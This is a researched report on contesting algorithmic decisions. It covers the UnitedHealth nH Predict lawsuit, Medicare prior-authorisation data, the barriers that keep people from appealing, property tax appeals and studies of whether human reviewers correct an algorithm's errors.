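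UnitedHealth Group's *Second Amended Answer to First Amended Class Action Complaint* (2026), filed on 4 September, denies the 90% allegation and says the reversal figure appears to relate to data for the whole Medicare Advantage market. It also denies that the plaintiffs' other figure, a reversal rate above 80% for prior authorisation, applies to the company's own denials. According to *Federal Court Orders Broad Discovery Against UHC in AI Coverage Denial Lawsuit*, an analysis by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, UnitedHealth's subsidiary Optum maintains that nH Predict only supports patient care and that qualified physicians decide what to cover.

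### What the court has decided

Medicare patients normally have to complete the official appeals process before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had done so. In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), the judge held that this rule applied to them but waived it, because patients who went without care during their appeals had allegedly become sicker or died, and a later payment couldn't undo that harm.

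The judge also thought that finishing the appeals process would be futile if, as the plaintiffs allege, UnitedHealth issues a new denial as soon as a patient wins an appeal, and pays the few claims that reach the late stages so that no case gets to the end. The court has to assume that the plaintiffs' facts are true at this point in a lawsuit, so the ruling doesn't establish either practice.

The complaint's account of Glennette Kell's case illustrates the first allegation. She had emergency leg surgery in August 2023, and UnitedHealth stopped paying for her nursing facility about two weeks after she arrived. The company sent another denial on 26 September, the day before an independent reviewer restored her cover, and a third notice on 5 October. This time the reviewer sided with the company, although Kell still couldn't walk, and she paid about $10,000 herself. Appeal statistics would count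 her case as one successful appeal followed by unsuccessful ones.

The second allegation, if true, would make the plaintiffs' 90% figure weaker evidence of error, though it helped persuade the judge to hear the case. Some of UnitedHealth's reversals would be tactical, made to keep late appeals out of court, and wouldn't show that the denial was wrong.

Two of the seven claims survived, both based on the insurance contract. Federal Medicare law overrides the other five. UnitedHealth told members in its documents that its clinical staff and physicians make coverage decisions, so the plaintiffs could win by showing that software made those decisions instead, without proving how often it was wrong.

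UnitedHealth then asked the court to limit the first round of evidence to whether it had used nH Predict on the named plaintiffs' claims, but the court refused. In January 2026 the plaintiffs complained that the company was still withholding documents about how it had developed the program and whether it disciplined employees for departing from it (*Plaintiffs’ Motion to Compel Discovery Responses and Production of Documents*, 2026).

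On 9 March 2026, a magistrate judge largely sided with the plaintiffs. ArentFox Schiff reports that UnitedHealth must hand over internal analyses of nH Predict, records of the savings it expected from buying naviHealth, and performance reviews and pay data for the staff involved. It must also identify the medical directors and care coordinators who took part in denying cover to 300 potential members of the class. Some of the documents go back to January 2017, before the company began using the program, so that the plaintiffs can compare its practices before and after.

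The order cited a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for this kind of care rose from 8.7% in 2019 to 22.7% in 2022. The timing fits the plaintiffs' account. But a rise in denials doesn't measure errors either, since an insurer might have been too generous before or might have received different requests.

The documents could show whether employees were free to depart from the forecast, which appeal statistics can't show. ArentFox Schiff expects the material to stay confidential, so the public may not see it. The true error rate of nH Predict is still unknown. As of UnitedHealth's September answer, the court hadn't certified a class, and nobody had proved that the algorithm decided any plaintiff's claim.

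### An AI pilot in traditional Medicare

Traditional Medicare, in which the government pays for care directly, has used prior authorisation much less. That began to change on 1 January 2026, when the government launched the Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) pilot. According to KFF, it tests AI and other technology on requests for selected services in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington. The services include skin substitutes for chronic wounds, nerve stimulator implants and some treatments for orthopaedic pain.

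Under the payment plan that Medicare announced in 2025, the companies reviewing the requests receive a share of the spending they prevent, adjusted for their scores on quality measures. A company paid this way can profit from a wrongful refusal that nobody challenges, so a low number of reversals would be poor evidence that its software works well.

Older programmes in traditional Medicare provide a rough baseline for the pilot's appeals. In 2022, patients and providers appealed 6.4% of refusals, and 28.7% of those appeals succeeded. The results varied greatly by service:

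| Service, 2022 | Refusals appealed | Appeals that succeeded | Refusals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-emergency ambulance transport | 19.6% | 26.3% | 5.2% |
| Certain hospital outpatient services | 6.6% | 22.2% | 1.5% |
| Certain medical equipment and supplies | 1.5% | 63.9% | 1.0% |

Medical equipment had by far the highest overturn rate but the smallest share of refusals reversed. Ranking the three programmes by overturn rate alone would make equipment refusals look much more worrying than ambulance refusals, although the proven minimum of errors was about five times as high for ambulances. KFF could not extend the comparison because Medicare's reports for 2023 and 2024 count appeals differently.

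### Reading high, low and missing overturn rates

A high overturn rate means that appealing has been worthwhile for the people who tried it, but a system with a high rate doesn't necessarily make more mistakes than one with a lower rate. Suppose two insurers each refuse 10,000 requests, and their reviewers decide every appeal correctly.

| | Insurer A | Insurer B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrongful refusals | 500 | 4,000 |
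| Wrongful refusals appealed | 300 | 800 |
| Correct refusals appealed | 30 | 1,200 |
| Overturn rate | 91% | 40% |
| Refusals reversed | 3% | 8% |

Insurer A wrongly refuses an eighth as many people as insurer B, but its much higher overturn rate makes it look worse. Its members may understand their refusals well enough to appeal only when they have a good case, while doctors at insurer B appeal almost at random. The share of all refusals that are reversed ranks the two insurers correctly here, but it wouldn't if B's members had appealed only 200 of their wrongful refusals.

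A low overturn rate may mean that the algorithm is accurate, that people are bringing hopeless appeals, or that reviewers are repeating the algorithm's mistakes. A sudden fall in the rate could come from a better model or stricter reviewers. Checking a random sample of refused appeals would help distinguish between these explanations.

Some rates are published without the counts behind them. KFF points out that an insurer reporting 0% for 2025 didn't have to say whether it had rejected every appeal or received none. Without the number of appeals and refusals, nobody can calculate a minimum error rate from Medicare Advantage's 67%. In July 2026 the agency that runs Medicare told insurers that it expects these counts in future reports, and a proposed rule would make them compulsory. A bill before Congress would also require Medicare Advantage plans to report how many requests they approved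 or denied using technology such as AI.

None of this would apply to the health plans that private employers fund themselves. These plans cover most American workers with insurance through their jobs, and they publish no prior authorisation data.

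## Who uses these channels, and who does not?

Most people who receive an adverse decision never challenge it. In Medicare Advantage, patients and doctors appealed only 11.5% of refusals. Some people don't appeal because the likely gain isn't worth the trouble, but this can explain only the choices of people who know they can appeal and are able to see it through. An affected person has to learn that an algorithm made the decision, find out that they can challenge it, judge the challenge worth the effort, complete it and wait for the answer.

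Small differences at each step produce a large difference at the end. If 90% of one group and 80% of another get past each of the five steps, 59% of the first group and 33% of the second reach a result. Meta's cross-check spared prominent users all five steps, because staff reviewed their posts without the users having to ask.

### Where people drop out

Herd and Moynihan (2018), in *Administrative Burden*, divide the costs of dealing with government into three kinds. Learning costs are the effort of finding out what is available, compliance costs are the forms, documents and delays, and psychological costs include stress and stigma. The same costs arise when people deal with a company:

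| Step | Main cost | How Joyce might drop out |
|---|---|---|
| Learning that an algorithm decided | Learning | The message says "our team" closed her account |
| Knowing that a route exists | Learning | The appeal form is in an app she can no longer open |
| Judging it worth the effort | Psychological | She expects nobody to believe her |
| Completing it | Compliance | The clinic is slow to confirm the trips |
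| Waiting | Compliance and psychological | She needs money and starts driving for a rival |

Joyce can complain without knowing that software closed her account, but she may not realise that Article 22 applies. She may also send the wrong evidence. If she thinks a person decided her case, she might write about her years of good service when she needs to send the clinic's address.

Telling people once that a route exists may not be enough to get them to use it. Bhargava and Manoli (2015), in *Psychological Frictions and the Incomplete Take-Up of Social Benefits*, studied 35,050 American taxpayers who had not claimed a tax credit after the tax authority wrote to them. Many claimed after a second letter, and more did so when that letter was simpler or displayed the amount more prominently. The credit was worth the same as before, so many of these people had wanted the money but had not taken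 in the first letter.

People who know about a channel still have to judge whether they can win. For *Identifying Algorithmic Decision Subjects' Needs for Meaningful Contestability* (2025), Yurrita, Verma and colleagues interviewed 21 people who rented out their homes to tourists. Each read a mock letter in which their city accused them of renting illegally and said it used AI to find suspicious properties. The letter threatened a penalty of up to €21,750 and gave them six weeks to object by phone.

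All 21 participants first wanted to know why the system had flagged them. An information sheet gave the weights for features such as the street, the floor area and whether the tip-off was anonymous, but not what they had done wrong. "Tell me the things I have actually missed," one participant said. The hardest case to contest was that of an owner who had never rented out the property, because it is hard to prove that something did not happen. Joyce's case is easier because the clinic can confirm her trips.

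Paperwork is another obstacle. In the earlier example, $300 worth of trouble kept a fraudster from appealing but didn't stop Joyce. Deshpande and Li (2019), in *Who Is Screened Out?*, found that real burdens can have the opposite effect. When the US Social Security Administration closed field offices that helped people apply for disability benefits, applications in the surrounding areas fell by 10%, but the number of recipients fell by 16%. If the closures had mainly deterred people who didn't qualify, the number of recipients would have fallen by a smaller percentage than applications.

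The largest effects were among people with little education and moderately severe conditions. Some may not have applied, and others may have applied badly without help. The same form takes more effort for someone who is ill or reads poorly. The study covers first applications, not appeals, but it suggests that making a process harder can exclude the people it should serve.

Waiting for an appeal decision is harder for people without savings. A driver who can't go three weeks without income while the fraud team considers the case may have to find other work and stop answering the team's emails. The company may then record the appeal as abandoned, even if the driver was right.

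### Notices that don't reach people

New York City's Local Law 144, enforced since July 2023, requires employers that use certain automated hiring tools to publish a bias audit and notify candidates. In *Null Compliance* (Wright and colleagues, 2024), student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 and the required notices from 13.

The other employers may not have been breaking the law, because it covers only tools that play a large enough part in the decision, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. An applicant who finds no notice therefore can't tell whether the employer uses no such tool, considers its tool exempt or has ignored the law.

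Even an applicant who receives the notice may not get an alternative process. The law requires the notice to explain how to request one, but the city's rules don't oblige the employer to provide it, as Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt (2026) point out in *Do job seekers value procedure in AI hiring only for error correction?* Colorado's replacement for its 2024 AI Act, signed in May 2026 and effective from January 2027, also relies heavily on notice, along with explanations and human review.

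Travellers at American airports can decline a face scan at security and have an officer check their identity document instead, but this option is easy to miss. In 2025 the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against harmful uses of AI, published reports it had collected from travellers. Most said that officers had not told them they could decline. The reports came from people who responded to a campaign critical of face recognition, and those with bad experiences were probably more likely to respond. The reports therefore show that officers sometimes don't tell travellers about the option, but not how often this happens.

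### Property tax appeals in Cook County

Property tax records are unusually useful for studying who appeals, because they also include people who don't. In Cook County, Illinois, which includes Chicago, the assessor estimates the value of every home, and owners pay tax in proportion to that estimate. Owners can appeal to the assessor's office and then to a separate Board of Review.

Liu (2026), in *Fairness Drift*, examined 3.7 million annual property assessments from 2021 to 2024. Owners appealed about 13% of them to the assessor, and about half of those appeals led to a lower value. When one home's assessed value was 2.7 times another's, its owner was 6.5 percentage points more likely to appeal. If both owners appealed, the owner of the higher-valued home was 23 points more likely to get a reduction, and the average reduction was 3 points larger.

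The higher appeal rate makes financial sense. At Chicago's average tax rate of 1.69%, cutting a home's value by 5% saves the owner of a $200,000 home $169 a year and the owner of a $543,000 home $459. The paperwork is much the same for both. It is less clear why owners of expensive homes also win more often, since they were not significantly more likely to hire a professional representative than other owners who appealed.

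Appeals also varied with the racial makeup of the neighbourhood. At the same assessed value, owners in neighbourhoods where everyone is Black or Hispanic were about 5 percentage points less likely to appeal than owners in neighbourhoods with no Black or Hispanic residents. Those who did appeal were 12 points less likely to have a representative but 8 points more likely to get a reduction, perhaps because they appealed only when the mistake was obvious. If so, many less obvious mistakes would go uncorrected, but Liu could not observe how many of the owners who did not appeal had a good case.

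### Did the appeals undo a fairer algorithm?

For years, Cook County valued cheap homes too highly relative to expensive ones. In 2021 the assessor introduced a machine-learning model in Chicago that used more detailed location data. If owners of expensive homes then won most of the reductions on appeal, the old unfairness could return.

Liu first measures how the ratio of assessed value to sale price changes as homes get more expensive. In a fair system all homes would have the same ratio, so the slope of this relationship would be zero. In Chicago in 2020 the slope was −0.43, which means a home selling for twice as much as another had a ratio about 26% lower.

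The county reassesses a third of its territory each year, so the suburbs kept their old values when Chicago got its new ones. This allows a comparison called difference-in-differences:

effect = (Chicago after − Chicago before) − (suburbs after − suburbs before),

where each term is a slope. Subtracting the change in the suburbs removes anything that affected the whole county, such as a general shift in the housing market. The method assumes that without the reform the slopes in both places would have changed by the same amount. Before 2021 they had moved roughly in parallel, which supports the assumption.

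The reform raised Chicago's slope by 0.216, removing about half of the unfairness. If one home sells for twice the price of another, the gap in the ratio between them would shrink from 26% to about 14%. The statistical evidence is weaker than one might expect from 176,567 sales, because the county has only three regions. Liu's preferred test gives a p-value of 0.03 for this estimate and 0.08 for a version that doesn't account for neighbourhood race. The estimate measures the combined effect of the new data, model and procedures.

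Liu then repeated the calculation with the values that stood after each stage of appeal:

| Assessed value used | Chicago's slope in 2020 | Effect of the reform |
|---|---|---|
| First value, before any appeal | −0.430 | +0.216 |
| After appeals to the assessor | −0.432 | +0.219 |
| After the Board of Review | −0.433 | +0.216 |

The appeals did not undo the reform, but as a whole they had not corrected the old unfairness either. Owners of cheap homes had been overcharged for years and had the right to appeal, yet the slope in 2020 was almost the same before and after appeals (first column of figures). A pandemic adjustment that year makes this comparison less clean.

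The difference-in-differences result also can't show that appeals are fair. If appeals favoured expensive homes equally in Chicago and the suburbs, before and after 2021, the subtraction would remove that advantage from the estimate.

Appeals had little effect in either direction because they changed values so little, lowering the average in Liu's sales data by only 1.2%. Across all homes, an owner whose assessed value was 2.7 times higher received an extra reduction of about 0.9% of the home's value, which would move the slope by roughly 0.01. The better model moved the slope about twenty times as much, and it also helped people who had never appealed.

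The new model didn't help everywhere. In the southern suburbs, prices in the cheapest neighbourhoods nearly doubled between 2017 and 2022, then stalled in 2023, just as the model set new values there. The model made assessments no fairer between cheap and expensive homes, and it overvalued homes where prices had been rising fastest. Until the next reassessment, owners there had to rely on appeals, and many belonged to the groups least likely to appeal.

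### What job applicants say they want

Low use of a channel could also mean that people don't want it. Wang and colleagues tested this with a conjoint experiment, in which people choose between options whose features vary at random. Each of 1,919 American job seekers chose eight times between two hiring systems. The systems varied in who made the decision, what share of qualified applicants they wrongly rejected (10%, 20% or 30%), and whether they offered an explanation, an opt-out, an appeal to a human or an independent bias audit.

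Because the features varied independently, the experiment could estimate how much each one raised the chance that an applicant would pick a system:

| Change to the system | Rise in the chance of being chosen |
|---|---|
| AI suggests and a human decides, instead of AI alone | 28.7 points |
| Wrongful rejections fall from 30% to 10% | 28.5 points |
| AI screens and a human chooses among those who pass, instead of AI alone | 25.7 points |
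| Appeal to a human | 15.6 points |
| Opt-out | 12.9 points |
| Explanation | 12.8 points |
| Bias audit | 6.8 points |

Applicants wanted these channels, and valued an appeal or opt-out about twice as much as an audit. They valued having a human make the decision as much as a large reduction in errors.

The experiment then tested whether people value a channel only because it corrects mistakes. Among 100 qualified applicants, appeals can overturn at most 10 wrongful rejections if the system's error rate is 10%, and at most 30 if it is 30%. Someone who cared only about getting a wrongful rejection overturned should therefore value an appeal much more at the higher error rate.

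The applicants valued an appeal, an opt-out and an audit about the same whether the error rate was low or high. Wang and colleagues had decided beforehand to treat any change of less than 5 points as negligible. The value of an appeal changed by no more than 3 points, and the changes for the opt-out and the audit were also negligible. Human involvement was worth 28.5 points at the lowest error rate and 23.9 at the highest, so it did not become more valuable as errors increased.

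One explanation is that people value being heard and treated with respect, whatever the outcome. But applicants may have assumed that an employer with a bad algorithm would also run a bad appeal process. They may also have taken the offer of an appeal as a sign that the system was better than its stated error rate suggested. They may even have just counted the attractive features on each side of the screen.

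The result for AI screening is probably the most worrying. The human sees only the applicants who pass, so nobody rejected by the AI gets a human decision. Applicants still liked this almost as much as having a human decide every case. An employer could make its system more popular by adding a person who can't help the people it wrongly rejects.

The choices were hypothetical, and the channels appeared to take no time, effort or money to use. Applicants didn't have to find a form, gather documents or wait, and they couldn't reject both systems. Their answers show which channels they would like an employer to offer, but not how many of them would use one.

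### What applicants choose in practice

Jabarian and Henkel (2025), in *Voice AI in Firms*, worked with a recruitment firm to randomly assign 70,000 job applicants to an interview with a human recruiter, an interview with an AI voice agent, or a choice between the two. Of those who could choose, 78% picked the AI.

The field experiment and the conjoint experiment concerned different roles for AI, so their seemingly opposite results may not conflict. In the field experiment, human recruiters evaluated every interview and decided whom to hire, so choosing the AI interviewer didn't mean giving up a human decision. This arrangement resembles the most popular one in the conjoint experiment, where the AI assists and a human decides.

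Applicants may also have had good reason to prefer the AI, since those assigned to it received 12% more job offers than those assigned to a human interviewer. Applicants with lower test scores were more likely to choose the AI, perhaps because they expected a person to judge them more harshly.

Opt-out rights can be necessary even when most applicants choose the AI, though an employer might cite the 78% as evidence against them. More than a fifth of applicants chose a person, and some may have had a good reason, such as a stammer that the software might misunderstand. The right to opt out doesn't stop the majority from using the AI.

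The result also suggests that the right may be affordable, since a firm with similar applicants would need human interviewers for about 22% of them. It is less informative about a right to a human decision, because nobody in the experiment had to choose whether a human or an AI made the final decision.

### Whom people trust to review a decision

Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *What's the Appeal?*, asked people to choose between ways of reviewing an algorithmic decision. Participants preferred a human reviewer, a chance to take part and a quick answer. Wang and colleagues note that the type and speed of the review mattered more to participants than the reviewer's identity. A company that hires human reviewers but makes people wait weeks, or never lets them speak, would fail to provide much of what they want.

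How an organisation describes the human's job also affects trust. *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making* (Yurrita, Verma and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 223 people read about a city looking for illegal holiday rentals. Some read that software alone decided whether to send a warning, and others that a civil servant evaluated the software's result and then decided.

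Participants rated the civil servant working with the software as more able, benevolent and honest than the software alone. The difference was largest for ability, where it accounted for about 32% of the variation in ratings. The average benevolence rating rose from −1.68 to −0.49 on a scale from −3 to 3, so people still doubted that the city cared about them. Whether the software followed fixed rules or calculated probabilities made no clear difference.

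Some earlier studies found that adding a human made no difference to how fair people thought a decision was. Yurrita and colleagues suggest that this was because the humans in those studies only supervised the software, whereas the civil servant in their own study made the final decision. However, participants were judging a description, so they could not know whether the civil servant would catch more mistakes.

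The 21 people in the interview study also generally preferred a human reviewer, because they thought a person could deal with unclear cases and change the result. They wanted someone who would listen, and many thought the reviewer should also understand AI. Many asked for an independent third party, since the city knew far more than they did about the system and the rules. Most participants had professional or technical backgrounds, such as computing, engineering or law. People with less education would probably need even more help.

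Participants expected to deal with their own cases individually, but thought it would be easier to challenge the system itself as a group. Joyce sees only her own closed account, so she would have to compare letters with other drivers to spot the pattern.

The participants also agreed that correcting the AI's mistakes shouldn't be their responsibility, and a few wanted compensation for the time it took. One participant wanted the city's employees to contest the AI's result before sending a letter. This would protect people who would otherwise drop out at any of the five steps, as long as the employees noticed the mistakes.

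## Do human reviewers correct the algorithm's mistakes?

To reopen Joyce's account, a reviewer has to notice that the software got her case wrong and then be willing to contradict it. Automation bias makes both less likely. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) describes two kinds of error that it causes: errors of omission, where a person misses a problem because the software didn't flag it, and errors of commission, where a person acts on a wrong recommendation despite evidence against it. A reviewer who had the clinic's letter and still kept Joyce's account closed would be making an error of commission.

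The opposite tendency is distrust, or "algorithm aversion", in which people ignore software after seeing it make mistakes, even if it is more accurate than they are. They often do this selectively, rejecting advice that conflicts with their own view and accepting advice that confirms it. Distrust helps Joyce only if the reviewer happens to distrust the software in the cases it got wrong.

De-Arteaga and colleagues note that most evidence of automation bias comes from work such as flying aircraft or diagnosing illness, where a person could in principle find the right answer. Evidence of algorithm aversion comes mostly from forecasting, such as predicting whether a defendant will be arrested again. Joyce's case is more like a diagnosis, since her trips either took place or didn't. A loan application requires a forecast, so even a careful reviewer can't be sure whether the algorithm is right.

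### Why reviewers go along with a score

If a member of the fraud team sees the score of 86 before opening Joyce's file, they start out suspecting fraud, and the repeated trips then look like confirmation. Psychologists call this anchoring. People adjust their view from a starting point, but usually not far enough. Someone who read the clinic's letter first might find the same trips unremarkable.

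*Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), by the European Data Protection Supervisor, which monitors how EU institutions handle personal data, describes studies in which wrong suggestions misled human reviewers. In one study, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, even among experienced radiologists. In another, 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a simple explanation. Explanations meant to help an organisation's reviewers may therefore make a wrong score more persuasive.

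Workload makes this worse, because checking a score takes longer than accepting it. A reviewer with four minutes per file can't wait for a dialysis clinic to answer the phone. Many reviewers also see only the facts the software used, so they can weigh those facts differently but can't tell when an important one is missing.

Disagreeing can also be risky for the reviewer. The EDPS points out that staff may fear the consequences if they override a system that later turns out to be right. Suppose Joyce's company blames a reviewer ten times as much for reopening a fraudster's account as for keeping an honest driver out. If *p* is the reviewer's estimate of the chance that the driver is honest, reopening the account is the safer choice for the reviewer only when

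*p* × 1 > (1 − *p*) × 10,

which means that *p* must be above about 91%. A reviewer who is 85% sure that Joyce is honest would leave her account closed. That reviewer has understood the evidence, so training about automation bias wouldn't help.

### A fault in a child-welfare tool

Some of the best evidence that staff can catch an algorithm's mistakes comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Screeners at its child-welfare hotline take calls about suspected abuse or neglect and decide whether to send a social worker to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses administrative records to calculate a risk score from 1 to 20. If a child's score for the risk of being removed from home was 18 or higher, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and a screener needed a supervisor's approval to close the case without investigating.

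The county later discovered that a fault had fed the tool wrong inputs, often zeros, which made some families' scores too low or too high. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what screeners had seen and done. Their data cover 11,802 referrals from January 2015 to December 2017. Most of the faulty scores were close to the correct ones.

The screeners used the tool but did not follow it blindly. Before its introduction, they investigated 58% of the cases that would have qualified for the mandatory label, and afterwards 71%. Among cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they investigated almost 60% of those whose score was too low, compared with about 30% of the others. Social workers' visits suggest these were good decisions. The county accepted for services more than half of the investigated families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with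 15% of the other investigated families in the same band.

A score that is too high is the more worrying error for a family that has done nothing wrong. Screeners clearly corrected these errors only in the highest band, where they investigated 66% of all the cases the tool displayed as mandatory and still investigated 57% of those it had labelled mandatory by mistake. Some investigations in the mislabelled cases may have been justified by what the caller said, since the score was never supposed to be the only consideration. Even so, screeners seem to have been better at spotting dangers the tool had missed than at clearing families it had wrongly flagged.

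The direction of the error may have a different effect in other settings. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow those that were too lenient for violent offenders.

The Allegheny screeners had several advantages. They heard the calls and could open the underlying records, which still contained the correct family history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and De-Arteaga and colleagues question whether staff hired later would do as well. The tool gave no explanation for its scores. An explanation might have exposed the wrong inputs, or it might have persuaded screeners not to open the records. The study didn't vary these conditions, so it can't show which mattered most.

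### Polish job centres

Between 2014 and 2019, Polish job centres used a program to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined what help they could apply for. It calculated a score from personal data and answers to standard questions. The question about the main obstacle to returning to work had 22 possible answers, according to HIIG, a Berlin internet research institute. The program put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

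Advisers could change the result, but they reportedly did so in well under 1% of cases. The low rate alone doesn't prove that they checked poorly, but their working conditions made overrides difficult. The EDPS describes heavy workloads, too little training and no clear guidance on when to override the program. Some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. The way the program presented its results also made it hard to judge whether they suited the person concerned.

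Jobseekers could not force an adviser to reconsider. In *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska found that profiling deprived jobseekers of a right of appeal. Fundacja Panoptykon, a Polish digital rights group, called for such a right after studying statistics from 100 labour offices.

### Discriminatory advice about applicants

In 2023, the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether professionals would resist discriminatory advice (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, 2025). It recruited 1,411 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany. Each chose 12 times between two applicants for a job or a loan.

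The applicants were 528 members of the public who had earlier added up numbers for five minutes and played a game in which they decided how much of a loan to repay. The professionals earned more if an applicant they chose had done more sums or repaid more. About a third of the professionals decided without a model. Another third saw ratings from a "fair" model that ignored gender and nationality. The rest saw ratings from a "generic" model that used both and favoured men strongly and Germans somewhat. The researchers warned this last group that relying on the model could lead them to discriminate.

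The professionals chose the applicant with the better rating only about 55% of the time, even when the two ratings were far apart, and they followed the fair model no more often than the discriminatory one. Without AI, they favoured women. The fair model removed that bias, while the generic model turned it into a bias against women and led them to discriminate against Italians.

*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, a conference paper on the same experiment, concludes that the participants showed algorithm aversion rather than automation bias, which fits how often they rejected the advice. But even frequent rejection may not protect the people the advice disadvantages. If a model's advice changes only close decisions, and always in favour of men, women still lose out.

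The professionals also chose poorly when to disagree with the ratings. Most would have earned more by following them every time, and those with AI earned no more on average than those without it. They overrode the fair model partly to choose the kinds of people they already preferred. In later interviews, 13 participants said they saw their role as representing their employer, and they were unwilling to challenge its guidelines. The experiment used adding up numbers as a crude substitute for a job, but the pressure these participants described would exist in a real personnel department too.

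HRD's *Human decisions in recruitment mirror AI bias* reports that people's choices also mirrored biased recommendations in a later experiment at the University of Washington. Participants chose three of five candidates to interview, and the four qualified candidates had equal credentials. The researchers simulated the recommendations to control how biased they were, so neither hiring experiment tested advice from a current language model, which can argue for its recommendation in detail. The study of clinicians suggests that such arguments could make wrong advice harder to resist.

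### A random test at the Board of Veterans' Appeals

The US Board of Veterans' Appeals, whose judges decide disputes about veterans' benefits without an algorithm, had staff attorneys whose full-time job was to find mistakes in draft decisions. It randomly selected 5% to 10% of drafts for their review. If the attorneys found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before the Board issued it.

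*Quality Review of Mass Adjudication* (Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues, 2019) used records of nearly 600,000 cases to test whether the attorneys' reviews helped. The reviews had no appreciable effect on how many decisions veterans appealed or how many the court above the Board sent back. Cases were selected for review at random, so the result can't be explained by the attorneys having received harder cases.

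The Board also used the reviews to calculate the "accuracy rate" it reported to Congress, which was between 91% and 95% for more than a decade. *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an account of the study from SIEPR, a Stanford research institute, says the rate stayed high because the Board counted errors very leniently. At a rate of 94%, the attorneys would have objected to only 6 of every 100 drafts, so the other 94 would have gone out unchanged even if the judges had accepted every objection.

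When veterans appealed decisions that the attorneys had passed as error-free, the court sent nearly three-quarters of them back. That figure covers only the appealed decisions, but it suggests that the attorneys applied a much weaker standard than the court.

In *VA Disability Benefits*, Congress's audit office, the GAO, later reported shortcomings in how the Board calculated its accuracy rate. It also recommended that the Board monitor whether judges correct the errors that reviewers flag. According to the GAO, the Board included this monitoring in a written procedure in December 2024. A fraud team could have the same problem if the company judges it by how rarely anyone finds a mistake in its work, because whoever checks that work then has a reason not to look closely.

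### Reviewing every case, or only the appeals

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, combined 370 results from 106 experiments that compared people working with AI to people or AI working alone. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. On average, people and AI together performed significantly worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation (Hedges' *g* = −0.23).

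Comparing the combination with the better of people or software alone is a demanding test. If software alone is right 90% of the time, people alone 80% and the combination 86%, the combination counts as a failure even though people did better with the software than without it. MIT Sloan, where the researchers work, reports that combinations were more promising for tasks in which people outperformed the AI.

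Appeals give reviewers a different set of cases, so this result does not necessarily count against human review. In the earlier example, an agency's software refused 10,000 applications, 9,000 of them correctly. Its reviewers reversed 80% of the wrongful refusals they saw and 10% of the correct ones.

| Cases that reviewers read | Number | Software right | Reviewers right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All refusals | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 8,900 (89%) |
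| Appealed refusals only | 850 | 450 (53%) | 725 (85%) |

If these reviewers read every refusal, they would make slightly more mistakes than the software. They do far better than the software on appealed refusals, because people who were wrongly refused are much more likely to appeal. The same reviewers can therefore work well as an appeal body even if they would be a poor check on the whole system.

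In a 2022 review of policies on human oversight of government algorithms, Ben Green argued that people are mostly unable to do the checking these policies expect of them, and that the policies lend legitimacy to flawed systems. The Allegheny screeners are a partial exception to his first point. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) shares the second concern, warning that organisations may test their software less thoroughly if they assume that staff will catch its errors.

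### What the studies can say about appeals

Most of this research is about staff who see a score and then make or confirm a decision. Joyce's reviewer has a different task, because Joyce has complained and sent in a receipt and a letter that the software never processed.

| Setting | Who made the first judgment | Did reviewers have facts that it lacked? | Could the affected person add evidence? | Result |
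|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allegheny County hotline | Software | Yes, from the call and the full records | No | Staff investigated almost 60% of cases with underestimated scores in one band, compared with 30% of others |
| Polish job centres | Software | Possibly, from meeting the jobseeker | No right of appeal | Staff reportedly changed well under 1% of results |
| Joint Research Centre experiment | Software | No | No | Staff followed fair and discriminatory advice equally, about 55% of the time |
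| Board of Veterans' Appeals | A judge | Probably not | Not during this review | No appreciable effect on later appeals or reversals |

The pressures on reviewers probably carry over to appeals. A clinic's letter doesn't give the fraud team more time or make disagreeing with the score safer, and a reviewer who sees the score of 86 first could still read the letter with suspicion. The Polish case is a warning particularly for organisations whose managers discourage reversals. The veterans' study is most relevant to companies that measure the quality of their own reviews.

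The Joint Research Centre's results apply less well to appeals. Its participants were given the same facts about each applicant as the model, so they couldn't discover that it was wrong about a particular person. An appeal can give the reviewer facts the model lacked. The Allegheny results suggest that extra information helps, although the screeners found it themselves rather than getting it from the families under suspicion. A reviewer may trust a county database more than a letter from someone accused of fraud.

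None of these studies ran a direct test, which would give reviewers the same wrongful decisions and randomly vary whether they saw the person's evidence, and whether they saw it before or after the score. The evidence that reviewers often miss an algorithm's errors when left to find them is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they ignore errors someone has pointed out. The legal test of meaningful review depends on a reviewer's authority and competence, but these results suggest that the contents of the file matter just as much.

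### When the reviewer is a language model

Du, Li and Huang (2026), in *Reviewing the Reviewer*, tested an automated reviewer on real appeals from sellers whom a large online marketplace had restricted. Two of the researchers work at Amazon. When a first reviewer rejects an appeal, a more senior one, the "checker", looks at it again and may reinstate the seller. The researchers built a system that uses the language model Claude Sonnet 4.0 to predict the checker's decision.

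The system identifies the reasons for the rejection and looks up similar past appeals. It then determines which checks settled those appeals, such as confirming an invoice with a supplier, and searches the new file for evidence that would support the same checks. If something essential is missing, such as the original invoice, the system requests it. A specific request could be more useful to the affected person than another refusal.

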